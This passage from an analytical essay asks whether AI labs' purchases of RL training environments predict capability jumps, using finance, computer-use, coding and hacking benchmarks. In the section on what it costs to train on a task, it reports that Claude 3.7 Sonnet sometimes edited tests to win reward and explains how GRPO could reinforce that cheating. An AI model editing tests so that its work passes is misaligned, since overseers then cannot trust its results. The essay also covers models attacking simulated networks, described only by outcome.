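A lab can also train a model to imitate successful rollouts, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Or it can use rollouts in mid-training, where the model goes back to predicting the next word, but on material the lab has selected. Kourabi and Patel report that labs save rollouts and logs from earlier runs for this purpose, and that OpenAI pools them across projects. An environment bought for a shopping agent might therefore slightly improve a later general model.

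Imitation partly avoids the need for a minimum pass rate, because one good example is enough. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the bugs they had invented and collected 5,016 of its successful solutions. They trained a much weaker open model on these, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%. Difficulty still mattered. Training on many solutions to tasks that Claude solved repeatedly made the weaker model worse, so they used at most three solutions per task.

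The method needs a source of successful demonstrations, though. A lab that is behind can get them from a stronger model, whereas the leading lab has to pay people to write them or wait for its own model to succeed. A founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer fine-tuning to RL, partly because large RL systems are hard to build. Two labs could therefore buy the same environment and train on it quite differently.

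### Why some kinds of work yield more

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that AI gets better most easily at work that is easy to check. This "verifier's law" depends on five properties:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
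5. The score can rank solutions by how good they are.

Coding with good tests has the first four, while biology can fall far short on speed and scale. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a single biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, and many take days. At $500 per experiment, 64 rollouts with one experiment each would cost $32,000.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to check, so we would see this pattern even if hard-to-check work were just as trainable. Neither Wei's law nor Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index gives dates.

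Spending might help with the timing because, as Wei points out, people can make a task easier to check by first writing an answer key or a set of tests. Labs pay experts to do similar work. According to Patel and Kourabi, for example, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for judging answers to health questions. A domain that looked untrainable two years ago may be trainable now because someone paid for the rubrics.

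The fourth property, a score that tracks quality, is probably the hardest to buy. Fu and colleagues found a task whose instructions required checking a full identifier but whose test covered only the first seven characters, so a model that followed the instructions could fail. They also threw out solutions in which a model had used a command that could download the real fix.

Reward hacking can do damage even when it is fairly rare. Suppose one of 64 rollouts solves the problem honestly and six get the same reward by editing the tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did. GRPO gives all seven the same advantage, so six sevenths of the positive reinforcement goes to cheating. The 11% pass rate would look healthy and rise with training, but the model would mostly be learning to edit tests. Patel and Kourabi credit better environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring for a large fall in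 such behaviour in Claude 4, so extra spending on a domain may sometimes go into repairing tasks.

### What it costs to train on a task

Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing per task was a projection. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made it in August 2025 for about a year ahead. They assumed that each rollout would use 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), at the $15 per million that xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model:

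500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480

They then assumed that a lab would use each task five times across its experiments and final training runs, which gives $2,400. Rollouts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the same calculation with that length gives roughly $500.

The price per token is the most doubtful part of the estimate. Erdil and colleagues use the retail price because a lab could have sold the same computing to customers. But a lab can't always find more customers at that price, and its own costs are presumably lower. If the true cost were a tenth of the retail price, the figure would be $240. Kourabi and Patel call the cost of 64 attempts at a coding task "trivial" compared with that of laboratory experiments.

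Even $240 of computing is far more than the three cents it costs to invent a bug. Because poor tasks waste that computing, Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would turn away from mass-produced tasks within about a year. The growth of specialist vendors fits their prediction, but Z.ai's automatic pipelines do not. I suspect the outcome differs by domain, because a program can check an invented bug by running the tests but can't as easily check whether an invented company acquisition makes sense.

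### How far more training helps

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of how results improve with more RL computing, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that the pass rate on unseen questions follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling (not the advantage from the earlier formula). C_mid is the computing needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best method B was about 2, which means a model reaches 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

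Most of the improvement therefore comes within two doublings of compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. If the same curve applied, a tenfold increase could take a domain from 20% of its possible gain to 96% in a single model generation. The public would see a jump, even if the lab had bought the environments long before and only now trained on them properly.

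The curve predicts the rest of a run well once the run has started. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly forecast the next 50,000. Some choices, such as the numerical precision of the final layer, raised the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. A larger model had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's final score using a sixth as much RL compute.

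However, they held the training questions fixed, at about 53,000 mathematics problems, so the curve shows only the return on more practice with the same material. A forecaster who tracks purchases needs to know how much adding new material helps. New environments presumably raise the ceiling on performance, but nobody seems to have published a curve for that at a leading lab. Fu and colleagues come closest, with coding scores that kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and showed no sign of levelling off. But they trained by imitation, and their models were much smaller than those the leading labs use.

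Later work suggests the forecasts are less dependable outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the computing. The simpler rule did better for a model trained only on mathematics, while the S-curve did better when they added coding problems. Both forecast mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores were more erratic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the public data on RL scaling as thin and argues that labs have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3.

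### From contract to release

The table gives a rough estimate for each stage. The times for choosing tasks and for testing a finished model are guesses.

| Stage | Estimated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the tasks | 2 weeks to 6 months | Fu and colleagues' pipeline took two weeks; expert contracts last at least a quarter |
| Checking and choosing them | 2 to 4 weeks | The lab has to run its own model on each task |
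| RL training | 1 to 8 weeks | Large published runs used about 100,000 GPU-hours; leading labs' runs are probably much bigger |
| Testing and release | 1 to 3 months | No dated statement from a lab |
| Total | About 2 to 12 months | |

For tasks that experts write, the range is more like five to twelve months, with the upper figure allowing two quarters for writing and revision. Training may be fairly quick, because 1,000 GPUs can do 100,000 GPU-hours of work in about four days. Long tasks slow it down because the software must wait for the last rollouts to finish, although Kourabi and Patel describe a technique that roughly doubles the number of training steps in the same time. Biology experiments could take much longer.

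A lab can train on a purchased environment without waiting for a new pretraining run. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and for 18 months its gains came from RL and other late-stage training. New environments could go into whichever release came next. The lab could then use rollouts from those environments in the mid-training of a later model, so one purchase may produce a second, smaller gain months after the first.

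The public gets less warning than these figures suggest, because the lead time starts when outsiders learn of the spending. If a contract takes nine months to affect a released model and the vendor announces its revenue after six, the public gets three months of warning. In some cases the announcement could come after the improvement.

Halluminate's estimate that task complexity doubles every six to eight months implies that tasks also go out of date while people are making them. Shao reports that the company uses "complexity" to mean longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files. One of its benchmark tasks already requires a model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. Tasks designed for today's models but delivered in six months may be only about half as complex as the lab needs by then.

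Vendors can build for future models by including tasks that no current model can do, though some of those tasks may stay too hard. *SETA* (2026) describes an automatic alternative for terminal tasks, which makes each environment harder, easier or just different depending on how the model is doing in training. The simulated software stays useful for longer than the tasks. So a single old purchase is probably weak evidence about the next jump in capability. If a lab keeps buying new tasks in the same domain, that is a better sign that it still expects to make progress there.

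## Did capability jump where environments were bought?

On OpenAI's own tests, its March 2026 model was much better than its December 2025 model at building bankers' spreadsheets and at operating a computer. OpenAI had reportedly paid for training material in both areas. But when the data company Handshake gave the two models its own investment banking tasks, the newer one scored only two points higher.

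Finance, computer use and coding have the best public evidence, because each has spending reports and test scores with known dates. Most of the scores here are for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, since OpenAI published results for both on the same long list of tests.

### Finance

On 21 October 2025 Bloomberg reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping OpenAI train its models in a secretive project called Mercury. According to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025), the contractors earned $150 an hour to write requests in simple terms and build the Excel spreadsheets that answered them, such as a projection of a company's finances after a restructuring. OpenAI expected about one spreadsheet a week from each person. The contractors fixed any mistakes a reviewer found before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI may have used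 the results as RL tasks, as examples for its models to imitate, or as test questions. A spokesperson said only that experts help the company improve and evaluate its models.

The project was probably cheap. If 100 contractors had each delivered one spreadsheet a week from the date of the report until GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI would have received about 1,900 spreadsheets. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) reports that bankers needed an average of five hours to complete one of Handshake's tasks, but that Handshake paid for about 57 hours of bankers' time per published task, including rubrics, reviews and grading. At Mercury's hourly rate, five hours would cost $750 and 57 hours about $8,600, so all 1,900 spreadsheets would cost roughly $1.5 million to $16 million. Even the higher figure is under 2% of the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments in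 a year.

OpenAI measures this kind of work with an internal test of spreadsheet tasks that a junior investment banker might do. One task is to build a three-statement model, which links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow, with proper formatting and citations.

| Model | Release | Score on OpenAI's banking test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 59.1% |
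| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 88.5% |

The first and fourth scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), which attributes the improvement to close work with finance practitioners. The scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, and the last score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

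The lead time was only seven weeks, counted from Bloomberg's report to 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and the public first saw the score rise (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Counting to the release of GPT-5.4 would give about four and a half months, but the score had begun to rise well before then. GPT-5.1, released about three weeks after the report, was already 15 points ahead of GPT-5. A purchased task probably needs at least two months to affect a released model, so whatever improved GPT-5.1 must have started before the public knew about Mercury. It could have been Mercury itself, since El Chmouri gives no start date.

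It's also debatable whether the gain in March counts as a jump. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 the score rose by about 1.4 points a week. At that pace it would have reached about 85% by March, and it reached 87.3%. The two-point difference is too small to mean much, because OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.6%, nearly four points below the ordinary version. The whole rise from GPT-5 onwards may have been a jump over older models, but there seem to be no published scores for them.

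OpenAI has kept investing in finance. In September 2026 it released a version of ChatGPT for banks, designed with Morgan Stanley and Evercore, and it says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) that work with its partners will inform post-training. OpenAI's score tables for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind that product, don't include the banking test, on which GPT-5.5 had left little room for improvement. The public scores on that test therefore stop just as the evidence of spending on finance gets better.

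### Computer use

OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025, so it must have made at least some of the purchases more than seven months before releasing GPT-5.4. Kourabi and Patel did not report the purchases until January 2026, so anyone relying on their report had two months' warning.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 gives scores on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. GPT-5.2 completed 47.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 75.0%, the largest percentage-point gain in the comparison. People completed 72.4% in an earlier study.

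But if copies of websites had caused the gain, the biggest improvement should have been on websites. OpenAI also used WebArena-Verified, which tests work in a browser, and the score rose only from 65.4% to 67.3%. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had already learned most of what it could from the copies, and the later gain came from unreported desktop environments. If so, OpenAI's purchases for ChatGPT Agent did show its interest in computer use but were a poor guide to which computer tasks would improve next.

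Much of the gain may have come simply from showing the model screenshots at their original resolution. A model that can't read a small button will often miss it, however much it has been trained. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, originally scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified. When OpenAI gave the same model screenshots at their original resolution, it scored 74.0%. That 9.3-point increase is about a third of the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

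OpenAI also describes GPT-5.4 as its first general-purpose model with computer use built in. It had previously offered separate models for this, so some of the jump may come from adding an existing skill to the main model. But one customer that OpenAI quotes tried GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with about 73–79% for the earlier specialised models. Although OpenAI chose which customers to quote, this is some evidence of a real improvement outside the published tests.

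Progress on OSWorld-Verified then slowed. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 78.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 78.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, uses the harder OSWorld 2.0, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. These scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Pass rates don't measure such gains in speed, which matter a great deal to anyone paying for the work.

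### Coding

Labs have trained on coding since o1 in 2024, and it still seems to get more environments than any other domain. If the amount of spending determined the size of the next gain, coding should have had the largest one.

OpenAI's models improved little on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix real problems reported on GitHub. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, GPT-5.4 57.7%, and GPT-5.5 58.6%. Higher scores were possible, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%.

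Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests longer jobs that a programmer would do by typing commands. Scores rose from 62.2% for GPT-5.2 to 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. Each gain was several times larger than the same models' gain on SWE-Bench Pro.

The newer coding tests also show different amounts of improvement. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 42.7% to 63.9% on OpenAI's internal database migration tasks, but only from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE. Four models from three companies scored within that range on DeepSWE, but between 19.1% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSWE may no longer have tasks that separate good models from very good ones.

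Coding ability can still rise quickly after two years of heavy spending, but a forecaster who watched only SWE-Bench Pro or DeepSWE would have missed the rise.

### The two models side by side

Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains that start from different scores. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Log-odds allow for this:

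log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, and ln is the natural logarithm. A gain of 0.69 in log-odds means the odds of success have doubled. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

The table includes two tests from outside the three domains. GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as a sales presentation or a hospital schedule, and measures how often graders judge the model's work at least as good as a professional's. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, which need almost no environment.

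| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Computer use | 47.3% | 75.0% | +27.7 | +1.21 |
| OpenAI's banking test | Finance | 68.4% | 87.3% | +18.9 | +1.16 |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 70.9% | 83.0% | +12.1 | +0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Coding | 62.2% | 75.1% | +12.9 | +0.61 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Coding | 55.6% | 57.7% | +2.1 | +0.09 |
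| WebArena-Verified | Computer use | 65.4% | 67.3% | +1.9 | +0.09 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 92.4% | 92.8% | +0.4 | +0.06 |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | Finance | 59.5% | 56.0% | −3.5 | −0.14 |

Across OSWorld-Verified, the banking test, GDPval, SWE-Bench Pro and GPQA, the largest gains are in newer areas of spending, while coding, which had received the most money for the longest time, hardly improved. Taken alone, these five results would suggest that *growth* in spending predicts gains better than its level does. That is plausible, since a model probably learns more from the first few thousand tasks in a domain than from the next few thousand.

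The other three tests weaken the pattern a lot. In each domain, one test rose sharply and the other barely moved or fell. FinanceAgent, whose questions about companies' finances take an expert about 16 minutes to answer, fell. The average gain across the two tests in each domain was 0.65 for computer use, 0.51 for finance and 0.35 for coding. The newer domains still gained more, but six tests are far too few to rule out luck.

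The timing is also a problem, because most of the evidence that spending on office work and finance environments was growing quickly, such as the rise in Fleet's revenue, comes from 2026. Environments delivered that spring came too late for GPT-5.4. The only evidence from early enough to affect GPT-5.4 is Mercury, whose budget is unknown, and a set of website purchases without exact dates. The pattern fits growth in spending better than its level, but nobody has figures showing how much spending grew.

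### What else could have raised the scores

OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on GDPval with a reasoning setting it describes as slightly higher than GPT-5.2's. It used the highest setting on the other tests unless it noted otherwise. Extra computing doesn't seem to explain the banking result. GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost customers 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, scored only 3.3 points higher on the banking test and 3.2 points higher on GDPval.

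The tools available to a model can also affect its scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same professional tasks through different interfaces. Both models did better when they could type commands directly than when they had only a fixed set of office tools. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it noted that the model had new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. GDPval scores rose from 38.8% to 70.9% between those two models, a larger gain than the one that followed, but some of that gain may have come from the tools rather than from training.

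Log-odds are calculated as if every question could be solved, so they understate gains on tests with broken questions. If a tenth of a test's questions are broken and no model can get them right, a model that goes from 80% to 85% gains 0.35 in log-odds on the whole test but 0.75 on the questions that work. Gains on older tests such as GPQA could be understated in this way, which would make the newer domains look better by comparison. Log-odds are also only a rough guide for the banking test, because OpenAI reports an average score on it and the tasks may allow partial credit.

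Better coding is another possible explanation for the higher finance score. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79.3% on the banking test, a rise that accounts for about half of the total gain in log-odds. OpenAI built that model for programming but may also have trained it on banking tasks. A model often makes a spreadsheet by writing a short program, and Lau and colleagues traced 41% of GPT-5.4's failures on their banking tasks to faulty code or formulas. A lab that bought only coding environments might therefore still have seen its banking score rise. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2 on GDPval, so better coding doesn't seem to improve every kind of office work.

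### Did the banking gain extend beyond OpenAI's test?

BankerToolBench, a test created by Lau and colleagues at Handshake and McGill University, is the best available check. Its 100 tasks are based on real work by bankers, such as a merger analysis or a client presentation, and the model has to produce the finished files. Bankers wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 150 criteria. Another AI model checks the files against the rubric, and it agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other.

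GPT-5.2 scored 56.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 58.1%, a gain of 0.08 in log-odds, compared with 1.16 on OpenAI's test. The improvement was probably real, because GPT-5.4 did better on 70% of the tasks, but it was very small. Presentations and other side work did not hide a large gain in spreadsheets, since the score on the 37 tasks about financial modelling and scenario analysis rose only from 56.7% to 57.5%.

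The new model was also far from replacing a junior banker. Bankers gave 172 ratings to work by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and none was "sendable as-is". Lau and colleagues then used a lower standard, roughly that the work needed only light edits, and GPT-5.4 met it on 16% of tasks. In one task, the model had to show how Datadog's profits would change if it bought a smaller software company, PagerDuty. The model did the calculations in a separate program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet as fixed numbers, so nothing would have updated if a banker had changed the purchase price. The work scored 22 out of 100.

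If we add BankerToolBench to the two finance tests in the table, the average gain for finance falls from 0.51 to 0.36, almost the same as for coding.

Claude Opus 4.6's scores are another reason to doubt that OpenAI's internal test measures banking in general. It scored 64.1% on that test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model powers ChatGPT for Excel with finance-optimized reasoning*, 23 points behind GPT-5.4. On BankerToolBench the gap was only five points. OpenAI's test probably resembles the work that OpenAI trained its models to do. Mercury's contractors had to follow the industry's formatting rules, down to the italics on percentages, and the internal test also rewards proper formatting. There is no public evidence about who wrote the test.

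According to Lau and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first frontier models with public evidence that their makers had optimised them for investment banking. Opus 4.6 scored less than a percentage point higher than its predecessor. Google's Gemini, for which there was no such evidence, rose from 29.4% (2.5 Pro) to 53.6% (3.1 Pro). Google was catching up from a much lower score and may have trained on finance without disclosing it, but a forecaster who relied on public signs of interest in banking would have picked the wrong company.

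Mercor's APEX-Agents test allows a similar check on the earlier part of the rise. It covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both passed 27.3% of the banking tasks. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.2 scored almost 25 points higher than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 did improve on GPT-5 in consulting, from 12.3% to 22.7%, and in law, from 15.3% to 18.9%.

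These tests don't measure quite the same thing. Only 17% of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents involve producing a file, and the answer to many is a single number, so a model could get much better at building spreadsheets without scoring higher. Lau and colleagues also ran the OpenAI models at a lower thinking setting than OpenAI did. Some customers have reported improvements. VentureBeat quotes an employee of the investment firm Walleye Capital who said that GPT-5.4 was 30 points more accurate on the firm's own finance and Excel tests, though OpenAI supplied the quotation.

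The gain was probably real but narrow. OpenAI's models got much better at a particular kind of spreadsheet, but only a little of that improvement seems to have carried over to the rest of a junior banker's work. Someone who read about Mercury in October 2025 could have correctly predicted better scores on OpenAI's banking test, but would have been wrong to predict that AI would soon do a junior banker's job, at least by the following spring.

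Practice can also improve a model's performance on tasks it hasn't seen. Lau and colleagues trained two small open models on 80 of their tasks and tested them on the other 20, though the same group of bankers had written both sets. The smaller model's score rose from 1% to 13%, and the larger one's from 3% to between 12% and 14%, depending on the training method. The models improved even though more than half of all practice attempts scored zero, and up to a quarter of the tasks were useless for one of the methods because all attempts at each one got the same score.

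Lau and colleagues also added banking knowledge and formatting guidance to the instructions, which raised the scores of the models they tried. The models apparently had some of the necessary ability but didn't know the conventions of the job. Experts can teach those conventions through training tasks, so models may well improve further at finance.

### Tests written by sellers of training data

The best average on Halluminate's August 2026 test was 51%, so finance was not a solved problem four months after GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on OpenAI's test. Shao reports that people who work on company acquisitions wrote the tasks from anonymised private equity transactions. The models left out changes they should have made, chose the wrong method of analysis, or relied on instructions that a later message had replaced. There are no earlier scores, so we can't tell from this test whether spending on finance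 environments had raised scores.

A low score is good advertising for Halluminate's environments, and Handshake and Mercor have the same conflict of interest. The people who wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as they worked and make them harder. A low score on such a test may partly reflect how much effort the seller put into finding tasks that models fail.

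Once a test exists, the seller may want high scores, at least for its customers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 included praise for the model as the new leader on APEX-Agents. VentureBeat attributes the praise to Foody, Mercor's chief executive, who also co-wrote the APEX-Agents paper. The ranking may be accurate, but Mercor sells training data to AI labs, writes the test and publishes the results. It also put all 480 tasks online with their answers, so a lab could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Handshake published some of its tasks but kept others private so that it can check whether a model has merely learned the public ones.

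These conflicts make a model's score less trustworthy than the difference between two models' scores on the same test. Handshake benefits if every model looks inadequate, which makes its finding that no work was ready to send less convincing. But it has no obvious reason to understate GPT-5.4's two-point gain over GPT-5.2, since a company that sells banking data would rather show that such data works.

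OpenAI is not a neutral judge either, because it wrote both the banking test and GDPval. Of the finance tests discussed here, only FinanceAgent comes from a company whose main business is evaluation, Vals AI. GPT-5.5 scored 60.0% on it in April 2026, half a point more than GPT-5.2 scored in December. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4%.

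## Does capability also jump where few environments were bought?

Yes, in 2026 AI models made some of their largest gains in hacking and mathematics without a visible surge in environment purchases for either. Models seem to have improved at hacking mostly because they got better at programming and at long tasks in general. Mathematics needs few purchased environments because a free program can check a proof. A forecaster who looked only at spending within each domain would have missed both gains.

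### The jump in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The simulated network had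 no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended networks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best estimate of how far this was above trend. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a jump in *finding* flaws is weaker, because although companies reported far more flaws after April, they were also spending far more on looking for them.

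In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers write that when they released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to show the full gain. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, appeared soon afterwards. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times on it, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. That is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, about twice the largest gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on any of the tests compared earlier.

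However, it isn't clear that hacking improved more than everything else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as substantially better than Anthropic's earlier models at software engineering, reasoning, computer use and office work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses a general index of capability to argue that Anthropic made more than eight months of normal progress in two months, which would put the model roughly six months ahead. Being seven months ahead in hacking is hardly different, given that Epoch's interval is wide and the two estimates use different baselines.

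Mythos Preview is also probably a much larger model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists its price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. The larger size could have raised capability in every domain at once, without any change in the environments Anthropic bought.

### Why long tasks can jump by themselves

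An attack with many steps can go from nearly impossible to routine after a fairly small improvement in reliability. Suppose a model must get 32 steps right in a row, and each step succeeds with the same probability q:

chance of finishing = q^32

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A 30% chance of finishing, about what Mythos Preview achieved, corresponds to a 96.3% chance of success at each step. These figures are only an illustration, because a model can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But they show how training that makes a model generally more careful and persistent could produce a sudden jump in a domain the lab never trained on.

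AISI's next result looks like an example. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet on the long programming jobs in Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra had beaten Sol by only about 21 points.

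The attacks were also cheap. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to attacks on real companies, but all three models faced the same network, so comparing Sol with the two Astra models is still informative.

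### Labs did train on some security tasks

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* takes "not explicitly trained" to mean that Anthropic used no security-related tasks at all, but Anthropic's own wording could also allow for a few security tasks among thousands of coding ones. Anthropic's system card lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. It also mentions substantial post-training but gives no breakdown by domain, so outsiders can't tell which reading is correct.

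There is little sign of a market for security environments. Barber and Denain don't list security among the domains their interviewees discussed, and none of the startups that announced funding in 2026 named it as a speciality. But labs can build security environments themselves or use their own security data, and neither would show up as a purchase. Epoch's appendix mentions 15 simulated networks that OpenAI uses to test its own models. The same software could in principle be used for training, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Microsoft built its security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, on its own internal security data, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

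The Chinese lab Z.ai has published more about how its model GLM-5.3 learned to hack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* instead reports that the skills appeared as Z.ai trained the model in longer and more varied software environments, and that it was not a dedicated security model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles the two by reporting that Z.ai added environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its ability to *exploit* flaws rose more than intended.

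GLM-5.3 is unusually informative because it uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from post-training. The scores below are from Z.ai's notes on the model, *GLM-5.3*, and the last column uses the log-odds measure from the earlier comparison of OpenAI's models.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long jobs on the command line | 4.6% | 28.3% | +2.10 |
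| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | +1.31 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long coding tasks | 19.4% | 42.5% | +1.12 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 46.2% | 66.9% | +0.86 |
| CyberGym | Confirming flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | +0.48 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% | +0.32 |

The gain on ExploitBench is large, but it falls between the gains on the two tests of long programming work, as one would expect if building an exploit were mainly a long and difficult programming job. Scores on CyberGym, the test closest to what Z.ai says it rewarded, rose much less, probably partly because they have little room left to rise. Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and suspects the true share is higher.

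These results are consistent with transfer, meaning that training in one domain improves performance in another, but they don't prove it, because Z.ai changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of security training, someone would have to train the same model with and without it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, the nearest thing to an experiment

Moonshot, another Chinese lab, did roughly that in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes RL across "hundreds of downstream domains". Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit flaws rising steadily as this training grew, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the RL mix.

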